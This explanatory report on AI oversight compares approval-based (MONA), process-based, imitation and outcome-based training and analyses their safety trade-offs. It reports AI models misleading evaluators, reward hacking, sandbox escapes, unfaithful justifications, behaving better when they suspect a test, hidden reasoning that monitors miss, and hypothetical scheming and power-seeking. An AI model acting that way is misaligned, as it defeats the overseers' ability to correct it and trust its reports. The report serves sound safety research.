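| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. In the worst case, the readers were wrong 58.5% of the time about a question with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing.

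Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. The reading models learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. Some of its incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

The models were small even for 2024, and the evaluators worked quickly and without help from AI. More time would probably have reduced their errors. But the experiment shows why an overseer's accuracy on ordinary work does not reliably predict her accuracy on work from a system trained on her approval. The same problem could arise within a single step under MONA.

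### How much assistance helps

Scalable oversight is meant to keep overseers from falling behind in this way. Leike described an experiment in which people found more flaws in summaries when they could also read a language model's criticisms, although he called the effect fairly subtle. He also proposed a more general test. Researchers would add a hard-to-spot flaw to a real answer, show people either the original or the altered version, and measure whether AI help made them better at finding the flaw. An audience member warned that an assistant might simply recognise that someone had tampered with the answer, which would not help with natural mistakes.

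Debate has produced larger gains. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same reading test as Wen and colleagues. Two language models argued for opposing answers, and a person who could not see the passage chose between them. People chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor a debate. Wen and colleagues' readers heard only one side, so the presence of an opponent with a reason to expose false evidence may explain much of the contrast. But the two studies also differed in models, time limits and what the judges could see.

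These judges lacked information that the debaters had and could quote to them. An overseer who lacks the concepts needed to understand a plan has a harder task. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they could split the job into small tasks and listen to AI debates. He thinks human string theorists might be equally lost judging superhuman string theory. Evaluating work at the level of the best human experts should be much easier, and he argues that this may be enough for rapid progress on safety.

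*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how quickly oversight weakens as the system being overseen becomes more capable than its overseer. It used AI systems as overseers in four games, including a debate and a search for a backdoor hidden in code. When the system being overseen was 400 Elo points ahead in general ability, the overseers' estimated success rate was 51.7% in the debate game but less than 14% in each of the other three. Debate may therefore be unusually favourable to overseers. The estimates come from a mathematical model fitted to simple games, so they are only a rough guide to what people with good tools could do.

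Leike also pointed out that an assistant helping with very hard checks does work that the overseer can't evaluate, so she needs to know when to trust it. He suggested building up in levels, much as amplification does, starting with assistants trained on tasks that people can judge without help. But an assistant might be better than its overseers at recognising which tasks they can check, and behave well only on those. He did not know how to prevent this.

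### Mathematics without prior approval

In 2026, AI systems solved famous mathematical problems using methods that nobody had approved beforehand and hardly anyone understood afterwards. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers covering 372 open problems. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company gave its agents about 4,000 problems, and the average solution took as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by its public models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, says in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that most of the work began from a single prompt, which told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open.

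By a count Mowshowitz cites, the papers solved 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. AI reached this point very quickly. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that people mocked the leading models a few years ago for failing to multiply numbers reliably, and that AI made news in mid-2025 by matching the world's best school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By December 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

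The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November with the company's AI model, Claude. Alpöge was the person best placed to approve Claude's next steps. In an announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he writes that he had steered the work towards a promising combination of ideas, but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

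He released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, uses basic axioms to check that the argument has no gaps. The kernel accepts a step only if the rules of logic allow it, whereas a language model or a tired referee might judge the step by how plausible it looks.

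Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library had four things to establish:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the library's formal statement of the hypothesis, to make sure that it meant what mathematicians mean by it.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and obtained the same file.
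- Two independent tools compared the theorem he had proved with the library's statement and found that they were identical.
- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, confirmed that every step was valid. They worked on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original could not interfere.

People had to understand the statement and trust the checkers. They did not have to understand the proof.

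### Why the checker can replace foresight

Before computers could check proofs, a mathematician who received a very long and strange argument had to decide whether it was worth months of her time, using her judgement about which approaches tend to work. Checking whether a proof is valid with Lean doesn't require this judgement, because validity depends only on the written steps, and a computer can check them all in the same way, however baffling they are.

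The people who approve the statement also decide what counts as success before the search begins. A proof of a slightly different statement can't score well, because the comparison tools would detect the difference. An invalid proof wastes some computing time but does no damage, because the checker rejects it. Mathematicians can therefore safely let an agent look for something like the parcel firm's plan C, which nobody expected to work, because the checker would reject anything like plan D.

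The protection is weaker where nobody has used a checker. Only 127 of OpenAI's 372 solutions came with code that a computer could verify. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) reports that the company withdrew three papers and revised 14 more within a day. Mowshowitz notes that the three withdrawn papers came from a group without Lean proofs.

A checker also can't make people understand a proof. In comments collected in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, the New York University mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł objected that mathematics is about why things are true, and that the Riemann proof doesn't explain why. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. After OpenAI solved another famous problem in September, 28 Fields Medal winners warned in a letter that such work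 could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or questions. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed the letter.

A proof can be permanently correct while most of its value still depends on someone understanding it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. But he is confident that mathematicians who understood the ideas in them could do many new things, some of them practical, unless people are happy to leave the understanding to AI as well.

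People may come to understand a plan after it has worked. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people soon shortened the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to 300,000, with one version as short as 76,000, and that some Fields medallists have begun to understand it. If this continues, people will be able to follow, with an explanation, a proof that they could at first check only by its result. If they had needed to approve the proof in advance, someone would have had to explain it before anyone knew it was worth explaining.

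Theoretical computer scientists face a similar problem with the papers they receive. *Explaining the New Policies*, from the committee of STOC, a leading conference in the field, warns that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding the problems, the area or why anyone wanted to solve them. These people might give talks in which they couldn't answer basic questions. The committee also feared it would receive too many papers to discuss properly. It had received about 800 in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. STOC's public list shows 1,665.

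STOC now limits each author to five submissions and requires a video for each paper, in which at least one author explains the main ideas. Its *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The committee is prepared to reject a correct solution to an important problem if nobody can explain it, because a conference exists partly to spread understanding, which a proof checker cannot measure.

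### Why most plans have no proof checker

A computer could prove some things about the parcel agent's plan, such as that every parcel has a van and that no driver exceeds the legal hours. To prove that the plan is good, someone would have to specify exactly what the firm wants, including how much lost sleep and how many lost customers it would accept in return for lower costs. They would also have to make assumptions about how customers, drivers and rival firms will behave. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from these assumptions, but not that they are true.

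Wentworth makes the same point about buying a refrigerator. If an AI gave him a formal proof that a certain refrigerator was the best one for him by his long-term values, he could not verify it. The logic might be flawless, but he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof describes them correctly.

With government policy, people also disagree about what counts as success. Two ministers who accept the same forecast for a new tax can still differ about whether the tax would make the country better off. In long-term research, the problem is that nobody can formally state a discovery they haven't yet imagined. In both cases the evidence may take decades to arrive, and a failed attempt can do harm that a rejected proof does not.

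Many fields fall between these and mathematics because people can test their results by experiment. In Mowshowitz's article on the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky predicts that the methods behind the proof will make AI very good at anything with a definite test, and he worries that this includes making better AI. According to Defector's article, physics should hold out longer than mathematics, because only experiments can decide between equally consistent theories. If both are right, strategies that nobody approved in advance will become common first where tests are quick and conclusive. People will most need foresight for the remaining plans, and will have the least help in checking it.

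### Judging the agent instead of its plan

When people can't evaluate work directly, they often evaluate where it came from. Carlsmith calls these two approaches output-focused and process-focused evaluation. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate could read it and try to follow the arguments, or could check the authors' reputations and whether other physicists had reviewed it. STOC's videos are also a process-focused check, since they give reviewers evidence about the authors as well as the paper.

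Most real judgements combine the two. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be weak evidence. Similarly, a manager's review of an employee's code might catch honest mistakes but miss bugs hidden on purpose. The review can still be adequate if she has good reason to think the employee isn't trying to fool her.

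Carlsmith suggests gathering such evidence about AI systems by studying how their behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. Suppose people can check an AI's answers to physics problems at levels one and two, but not at level three. They could train it on level one and test it on level two. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level three. Similarly, the parcel firm could train its agent on single-day plans, then check its month-long plans before relying on a year-long one.

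People might also look inside the system for signs of deception, but the results so far are mixed. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. In earlier work, it had almost perfectly recognised when a model was writing the flawed code that researchers had deliberately trained it to write. It did no better than chance on models that had learned through ordinary training to mislead people.

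A good record can also mislead. An agent that wanted to hide something could behave perfectly on every plan people could check, and Carlsmith accepts that studying its behaviour would not reveal this. The manager's experience with monthly plans would justify trusting a yearly one only if she had separate reasons to believe the agent would treat them alike.

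## Whether keeping to approved plans makes an agent safe

Giving up plans like the parcel firm's Plan C is worthwhile only if it also protects the firm from plans like Plan D. It gave this kind of protection in the small tasks that Farquhar and colleagues built. But they designed each task around one known loophole, and a capable agent could do harm in other ways.

In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, Byrnes describes two ways an agent might come to seek power that nobody meant it to have. In the gradual one, the agent obtains a little money or access that it should not have, nobody notices, and it does better at its task, so training reinforces what it did. Over time it grows bolder and more skilful. In the sudden one, the agent behaves well throughout training but has formed a long-term goal of its own, which it pursues when it sees a chance.

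Byrnes accepts that approval-based training rules out the gradual route. In the scheme he examines, the auditor's score applies only to what the agent has done in a closed environment since its last proposal, so training never rewards it for anything it gained by acting in the world. In theory, the agent could accidentally leave the closed environment and score better because of what it found on the internet. Byrnes considers this far-fetched and thinks ordinary computer security would prevent it.

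### A harmful step that looks good

An agent trained on approval still has a reason to make each step look better than it is. The parcel agent might recommend a cheap carrier without mentioning that its insurance does not cover breakages. Holden Karnofsky, who has written about how developers might make very powerful AI safe if it arrived soon, argues that this habit is not the kind that leads to an AI escaping human control. Byrnes, who debated the method with him at length, is inclined to agree.

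Farquhar and colleagues explain that an agent rewarded for results over a long period has a reason to collect money, influence and computing power, because these help with almost any long project. Researchers call acquiring such resources a convergent instrumental subgoal. An agent rewarded for one step gains nothing from resources that help only later, so its cheating is more likely to produce useless work than a grab for power.

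This reply works only if no single step can do great damage. One command can erase a firm's records, and one message can reach every customer, so Farquhar and colleagues want designers to keep steps small. They call their claim that single-step cheating is easier to catch a pragmatic argument, and the evidence for it is mixed. Anyone who read the programs that simply listed the expected answers could see the trick. But Wen and colleagues' models misled readers and programmers who were also judging single pieces of work.

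One remedy for single-step cheating could make multi-step cheating worse. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Liang and others to discourage flattery by showing raters a simulation of what happens after the AI's answer. A rater who saw a flattered user make a bad decision would mark the flattery down. But her rating would then depend on outcomes, and that dependence was enough to bring multi-step cheating back in the loan experiment. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep outcomes out of the rating and use scalable oversight to help people judge the step itself.

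### Explanations that win approval

The overseer will often need an explanation before she can endorse an unfamiliar step, and the agent will learn which explanations win her approval. Byrnes points out that an agent with hours to think before an audit has a reason to imagine in detail how the auditor would react to each proposal it could make. He worries that this skill could carry over to other kinds of manipulation.

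Models already write persuasive explanations that are untrue. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers suggested by hints in the questions. The models often invented a justification for the wrong answer instead of mentioning the hint. Models can also leave out obstacles they know about when they report on their work. OpenAI's safety report on its GPT-6.2 models, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found them more likely to do this than GPT-6 Astra.

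Reading an agent's explanation can make an overseer worse at catching violations. In a simulation run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), one OpenAI model checked records of another's actions and missed 19% of those that contained a violation. When it could also read the other model's full written reasoning, it missed 51%. Exame notes that OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain why the checking model did worse, and that other researchers have found cases where reading the reasoning helped. Because both models came from OpenAI, they may have shared blind spots, so a human reviewer might have done better or worse.

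The overseer could refuse to hear explanations and judge only the proposed action. That would remove this way of winning undeserved approval, but it would also rule out plans she could endorse only after an explanation, and Christiano and Lindner count on those plans to keep approved agents competitive. A participant in the discussion of MONA defended approval training on more practical grounds, arguing that it must be easier to fool a person about the result of several weeks' work than about one step of it. If so, approval training reduces the problem without removing it.

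### Steps endorsed one at a time

Suppose the parcel agent proposes buying a small rival, then signing exclusive contracts with the railway stations for lockers, then offering discounts to shops that use no other carrier. None of the proposals is a trick, and the manager sees the sense in each one and approves it. Two years later the firm controls deliveries in the city and faces an investigation for abusing its position.

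Farquhar and colleagues accept that a path to a disastrous result might also be the path that seems best to people at every step. Their method offers no guarantee against this. They trace some of their concerns to Richard Ngo's 2020 essay *Arguments Against Myopic Training*.

Ngo does not think short-sighted training itself makes an agent safe. He argues that an overseer who trains a capable agent this way has to predict the long-term effects of its actions, so anything that could mislead her about those effects can also corrupt her approval. He imagines an agent that writes bestselling novels one paragraph at a time and plans one full of propaganda in favour of AI. To rate the opening paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, and reading her own prediction exposes her to the propaganda. It influences her slightly, so she rates the opening a little higher, and training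 reinforces the habit of planning such books.

Ngo argues that if a human overseer's prediction of propaganda were too vague to persuade her, she also could not judge any plan that depends on similar detail. If the agent were building a rocket, for example, she would have to recognise that it needed a particular bolt months before anyone fitted it. He thinks her forecasts are unlikely to be detailed enough for rockets but too vague for propaganda. The coding and loan experiments do not test this, because their first steps needed so little foresight.

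He also shows that any set of approval scores can be turned into rewards for an ordinary, far-sighted agent. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action *a* in situation *s*, and let *s′* be the situation that follows. The equivalent reward is

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′)

This example uses the parcel agent's first two options again, with no discounting and made-up approvals for a second and final step. Nothing follows the final step, so its reward equals its approval.

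| First move | Approval now | Best approval next | Reward now | Reward next | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop counting second attempts | 1 | 6 | 1 − 6 = −5 | 6 | 1 |
| Correct the address database | 4 | 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 3 | 4 |

The totals match the original approvals, so an agent that plans to the end of the task also corrects the database. Deducting 6 from the first reward cancels the advantage of reaching a situation where the manager would give a 6. Ngo concludes that any safety must come from the content of the approvals.

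In his reply to the essay, Shah accepted the mathematics but saw no reason to train an agent that way. Designers would need the approvals before they could calculate the rewards, and the agent would then have to work out from the rewards what it could have learned directly from the approvals. Rewards that people actually write, such as cost per parcel, contain no such correction. For Shah, the main benefit of approval is that small mistakes in it are unlikely to encourage a catastrophe, whereas small mistakes in a reward can. His example was a boat-racing game in which an agent went round in circles because the automatic score rewarded this. A person asked to approve each steering action would have objected.

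Ngo thought that a person watching closely enough to object could also have changed the reward. Shah answered that people are better at rating actions than at designing rewards. Another participant added that for approval to produce a dangerous agent, many separate judgements would have to err in the same direction. Ngo did not think the judgements were separate, because an overseer who rates every action by whether it will help to collect more berries will keep finding that more power helps.

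The manager's approvals in the locker example fail in the way Ngo describes because she asked the same question about cost each time. She would have had a better chance if she had also asked what the steps added up to, which she can do under MONA because she can see the history of the task. However, she has to recognise the pattern before the next step is carried out. Ngo's argument does not show that approval is as dangerous as a measured reward. In the coding task, the same rater gave the same scores under both methods, but the agents learned to write useless tests only under far-sighted training.

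### Goals that training did not intend

Byrnes worries more about the sudden route. An agent can learn a goal that earns high scores in training but leads it to do something else in new situations (*goal misgeneralisation*). Byrnes expects an agent to develop longer-term wishes even if it is trained only on its next score.

Applied to the parcel firm, his reasoning would be that the agent must predict how the manager expects costs to change in order to predict what she will approve. Her expectations are somewhat related to what actually happens, so forecasting costs helps the agent score well. It may therefore come to want low costs as well as high ratings. In ordinary conditions, both goals lead it to make the same proposals, and each high rating strengthens both. The goals require different actions when the agent finds an opportunity unlike anything in its training, such as taking over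 the firm's accounts. If it succeeds at the first attempt, the low rating comes too late to correct it.

If the agent ever gave up approval now for lower costs later, training would discourage it. Byrnes concedes this, but replies that an agent willing to make that trade might never need to during training. He also suspects that when several goals explain the past scores equally well, the kind of learning he has in mind tends to keep whichever goal it finds first.

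The agent would also have acquired the skills to act on its goal. Because it thinks privately for hours before each proposal, it is rewarded for planning, inventing methods that no person uses and recognising gaps in its own understanding. Byrnes doubts that practising these skills only in a closed environment would limit them to that environment. By analogy, if people were living in a computer simulation, they would never have been rewarded for influencing the world outside it, yet some people speculate about how they might.

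Ngo and Shah both think that short-sighted training probably won't produce short-sighted thinking. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop the kind of goals that could motivate it to deceive its trainers. He includes training on short tasks when it is meant to encourage long-term planning. An overseer who gives high marks for future usefulness may be encouraging such planning.

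Farquhar and colleagues describe how an agent with such a goal could also use an overseer-approved step to commit itself to a course of action. Their training gives the agent no reason to do so, but the kind of agent that performs well in other respects might also think it a good idea. They do not expect this to happen, though they call the concern reasonable.

Karnofsky answers, in a passage Byrnes quotes, that misgeneralised goals could still cause trouble, but that this is "noticeably less likely" than trouble from rewarding an agent for pursuing unintended results. He takes seriously the possibility that researchers will never learn to shape a model's motives directly and, with this kind of supervision, will not need to. He also suggests that unintended goals that happen to fit the scores might do less harm under approval-based training than under outcome-based training. Byrnes accepts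 that this is possible, but says he would describe it as outcome-based training being even worse.

If the alternative is "even worse", a developer choosing between the two kinds of training has a substantial reason to choose approval. Byrnes is considering a different choice, because he wants a strong reason to believe that an AI will not want to kill anyone. He would look for that reason by intervening in the AI's motives, so approval training is of little help to him.

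### Faithful copies of people

Imitation learning gives an agent no reason to persuade anyone, but the agent learns people's faults along with their skills. If dispatchers have for ten years falsely marked difficult customers as absent at the end of a shift, an agent that copies them will do the same across 400 vans. A manager who knew what had happened and rated those entries could train the agent to behave better than the dispatchers did.

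Human faults are at least familiar, which Byrnes finds reassuring when a model has learned almost entirely by predicting human writing, with only a tiny amount of reinforcement learning. He would expect it to plan only in ways, and for purposes, that are typical of people, and launching a coup against humanity is not typical. He doubts that such a model could transform the world. He also thinks that approval training with long unobserved thinking would weaken this reassurance, because it rewards inhuman methods as long as the auditor likes the resulting proposal.

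Even a model trained only to imitate may contain a capable planner. Farquhar and colleagues observe that models trained only to predict the next word can write whole paragraphs, because they imitate patterns that planning beings created. To predict an expert's next move in a long project, a model may have to work out what she is trying to achieve and how. Ngo asked what would make training favour a model that thinks about how the expert would pursue her goal over a model that has adopted the goal itself. The two models would behave identically on familiar tasks.

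One participant in that discussion thought the way imitation is scored provides an important protection. Training rewards the agent for matching what the overseer would have done, regardless of how well the answer would work, so a manipulative answer gets no reward unless she would have given it herself. Ngo thought this reasonable but did not expect systems trained by imitation to be competitive. The protection also depends on whom the agent copies. A model that copies a system trained on outcomes, like the smaller models DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions, can inherit whatever habits that system learned from its training.

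### What training on results has produced

These hazards are mostly predictions, whereas developers of outcome-trained models have reported real cases. On 31 August 2026, Anthropic published an early analysis of incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), the company also disclosed that its training had sometimes rewarded the wrong thing. In February it saw signs of reward hacking in a model called Claude Mythos Preview and discarded three days of training. In April it paused changes to its training tasks for about a month to review them, and found that more than 10% of those in use showed reward hacking, were broken or had wrong settings.

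Anthropic then tested what such faults could do by deliberately training a model on 80 real training tasks in which models had cheated, or could have. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its restricted environment, attack systems belonging to Anthropic and others, and change its own reward. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than the models Anthropic had released. The company concluded that a model that experiences a lot of reward hacking may learn to take long series of potentially harmful actions to complete a task. It did not present this as the only cause of the incidents.

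The experiment supports Karnofsky's view that rewarding unintended results is a serious danger in itself. It also makes single-step cheating look more harmful. MONA would still reward an agent for cheating within a step, and if small cheats can teach a model to behave badly in general, limiting the agent to small cheats is not enough. ITmedia's report does not separate tasks that models could cheat on in one step from those that needed several. Training one model on each kind would show whether both kinds of cheating lead to broader bad behavior in the same way.

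AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that in tests of hacking skill, every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat by breaking the rules or going beyond the task. One faulty test was impossible to pass, and a model attempting it was so persistent that it set off a security alert at the institute. When asked afterwards, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter a great deal. At OpenAI, a model reached the live internet during training in September 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* says the company's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

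Some cheating rates have since fallen sharply. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 test scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by going outside its permitted environment. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. OpenAI likewise found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions. Developers may therefore be able to greatly reduce cheating while still training on outcomes.

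The fall is hard to interpret, because the newest Claude models also suspected more often than earlier ones that they were being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, measuring how often Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated on one task. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions included a sentence saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference for the previous version. Anthropic has become less confident about its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, published in September, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low", citing the incidents in security tests.

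Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend their method for the systems that existed when they published it in 2025. They advised developers to look harder for reward hacking first, since people could probably still detect and fix it. They compared training against a weak detector to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, because the cheating that survives is the kind the detector misses. They thought a method like theirs might become necessary, though not sufficient, once people can no longer find or fix important kinds of cheating. The 2026 reports describe cheating that people did find, so they cannot show how close that point is.

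### Reasoning that nobody can read

People supervising an agent have been able to rely on a limit to how much it can reason silently. When a task needs many steps of thought in sequence, a model with this limit has to write its working down. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains that such a model could consider many harmful strategies at once without writing anything, but to develop one in detail it would have to write out its reasoning, which an overseer could read.

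That limitation is weakening. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are in decline. AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are declining faster than they had expected. One measure is the hardest mathematics problem a model can solve without written working. Earlier models managed problems that would take a strong student about six minutes, and GPT-6 Astra managed ones that would take about 40, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

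The trend will probably continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how OpenAI's methods affect silent reasoning. They found that models that are better at predicting text before any reinforcement learning can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some design changes have the same effect. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

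Reinforcement learning is thus only part of the cause, and rewarding approval instead of outcomes would not restore the missing text. It could even make the remaining text less informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats written reasoning as learned behaviour whose contents depend on the pressures of training. If an overseer rewards reasoning she likes, she pushes the model to write reasoning that looks good to her. The paper's training method, however, made written reasoning more useful to people checking a model's behaviour without rewarding the model for satisfying any particular checker.

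MONA depends less on written reasoning than some other kinds of step-by-step supervision. The parcel manager rates the proposal to move 300 addresses, and training ignores what happens later, whether or not she can read the agent's reasoning. Silent reasoning therefore does not restore the agent's reward for a multi-step scheme, but it makes it harder for her to notice that a proposal is misleading or that the agent has a goal of its own.

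Byrnes pointed out in 2023 that every approved step is the result of a process nobody sees. He would stop worrying about a sudden betrayal if that process were short enough, but he doubted that an agent so limited could do much useful work. Keeping an agent's written steps short now gives designers less control over its planning than it once did, because a one-sentence proposal may rest on a long calculation that left no record.

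## When the loss is worth accepting, and who would accept it

Keeping to approved plans costs the parcel firm some of its best options and protects it from only some of the harmful ones. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how often a free search would end in harm. In the invented example of four plans, an agent that needs the manager's endorsement picks one worth 7. An agent that searches freely finds either a good plan that nobody could have judged, worth 12, or a harmful one, worth −10. If *p* is the chance that the plan it finds is harmful, free search is worth on average

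12 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 12 − 22p

The two agents do equally well on average when 12 − 22*p* = 7, so the break-even value of *p* is 5/22, or about 23%. If harm is less likely than that, the firm does better on average with free search. The 5 is what the firm gives up by taking the endorsed plan instead of the good surprise, and the 22 is the gap between a good surprise and a bad one. Other payoffs can give a very different break-even value.

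| Endorsed plan | Good plan nobody could judge | Harmful plan | Break-even chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12 | −10 | 23% |
| 11 | 12 | −10 | 5% |
| 7 | 100 | −10 | 85% |
| 7 | 12 | −1,000 | 0.5% |

Researchers disagree partly because they have different rows in mind. Christiano hopes that people with enough help could endorse plans nearly as good as the best, as in the second row. Silver and Sutton expect the huge gains in the third row. Yudkowsky expects losses even worse than those in the fourth. Because he also thinks endorsed plans would be too weak to help, he would rather nobody built such systems.

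This calculation assumes the manager never approves a harmful plan. If she did so 5% of the time, approval would be worth 6.15 instead of 7, and the break-even point would rise to about 27%.

### How a harder search raises the risk

The chance of harm rises with the number of plans the agent considers. Suppose one plan in every hundred is a trick that gets a better measured result than any honest plan. The agent will choose a trick if it finds one, and the chance of finding at least one among *n* plans is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 10% for ten plans, 22% for 25 and 63% for 100. If the search also always finds a good surprise, the firm passes the break-even point at the 26th plan. Beyond that point, more searching still improves the expected measured result, but the firm would have done better with the endorsed plan.

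*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found a similar gap in small grid games adapted for language models. Training directly on the reward reliably raised it, but a hidden measure of safety did not improve and sometimes got worse.

Developers can also lower the risk by correcting what they reward. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company added an easier target, outside the assigned task, to some of the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the added target in 55.4% of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had penalised cheating on other tasks during Astra's training and used this test to check whether the effect carried over. The company warns that the result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

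To use the break-even, a firm would also have to estimate *p*. An estimate based on its own records would probably be wrong, because a harmful plan that nobody noticed would appear in them as a success.

### Harm that cannot be undone

An average is a fair guide for a firm that can recover from a bad plan and try again. If a harmful plan closes the firm, it also loses everything it would have earned later. Suppose the firm picks a new plan every quarter for ten years. Endorsed plans would bring in 40 × 7 = 280. Free search would bring in an average of

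(12 − 22p) × (1 − (1 − p)⁴⁰) / p

The fraction is the average number of plans the firm tries before it closes or the ten years end. The total falls below 280 once *p* passes about 2.7%. A 10% risk would be well worth taking once, but taking it every quarter would almost certainly close the firm.

This is one reason to treat reversible and irreversible actions differently. If the firm could spot a bad plan early and undo it at a cost of 2 instead of 10, the break-even for a single plan would rise from 23% to 36%.

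### The cost of training and the quality of the product

The calculation omits the cost of building each kind of agent. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) distinguishes between training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use a method without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

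A method can pass one test and fail the other. If the parcel manager spent two years rating proposals, the agent might be excellent but not be ready until a rival had taken the customers. An agent that copied the dispatchers might be ready in a week but plan no better than they do. Hubinger wants both kinds of competitiveness because a safe method doesn't make the world safer if nobody can use it.

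He assessed complete proposals rather than the four methods compared here, but both questions apply to them.

| Method | Can a developer afford the training? | Is the finished agent good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Yes, where records of good work exist | About as good as whoever it copies |
| Process-based supervision | Expensive if people mark the steps | Good at mathematics, unknown for long plans |
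| Approval, as in MONA | Probably expensive, since someone has to rate the steps | Unknown outside small tests |
| Outcomes | Cheap where a computer checks the result, expensive where each trial happens in the world | Excellent in games, mathematics and programming, unknown where results are hard to measure |

The strongest evidence, from AlphaGo Zero's wins and DeepSeek's gains in mathematics, is for outcome-based training in fields where a computer can check results. The claim that it takes a lot of resources in other fields rests mostly on Hubinger's expectation. He points out that reinforcement learning needs fresh attempts and learns slowly from each one, which is a problem when the environment is hard to simulate.

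DeepSeek's results are mixed evidence for imitation, because its smaller model did best by copying another model, but that model had learned from outcomes. Hubinger thought the loss from imitating human language would probably be acceptable for intellectual work such as general decision-making, but not for fine physical movement. He thought amplified imitation would fall short if some problems required a flash of insight that no team of people passing questions around could reproduce.

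This report's placement of process-based supervision is based on experiments, nearly all of which used mathematics. There is much less evidence for its placement of approval, mainly Lindner's estimate of the cost of collecting ratings and a few small experiments.

### When the designers of MONA would use it

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the agents of early 2025 because they thought the agents were too weak, and their work too low in stakes, to justify the loss. They made an exception for a developer that cares a great deal about one safety property, cannot tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and does not trust its monitor to catch them all. More generally, they expect MONA to be most valuable where results are hard to measure and people do not trust their ability to judge an agent's intermediate steps.

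The loss might be worth accepting for an agent with access to medical records. If a hospital could not tolerate even one hidden leak in 10,000 cases, a monitor that caught most leaks would not be enough.

They warned that, even with the models of 2025, a developer that uses a monitor's verdict as part of the reward should not also pass rewards back through the whole task unless it can tolerate an agent that hides its reasoning. The loan experiment showed how this could happen.

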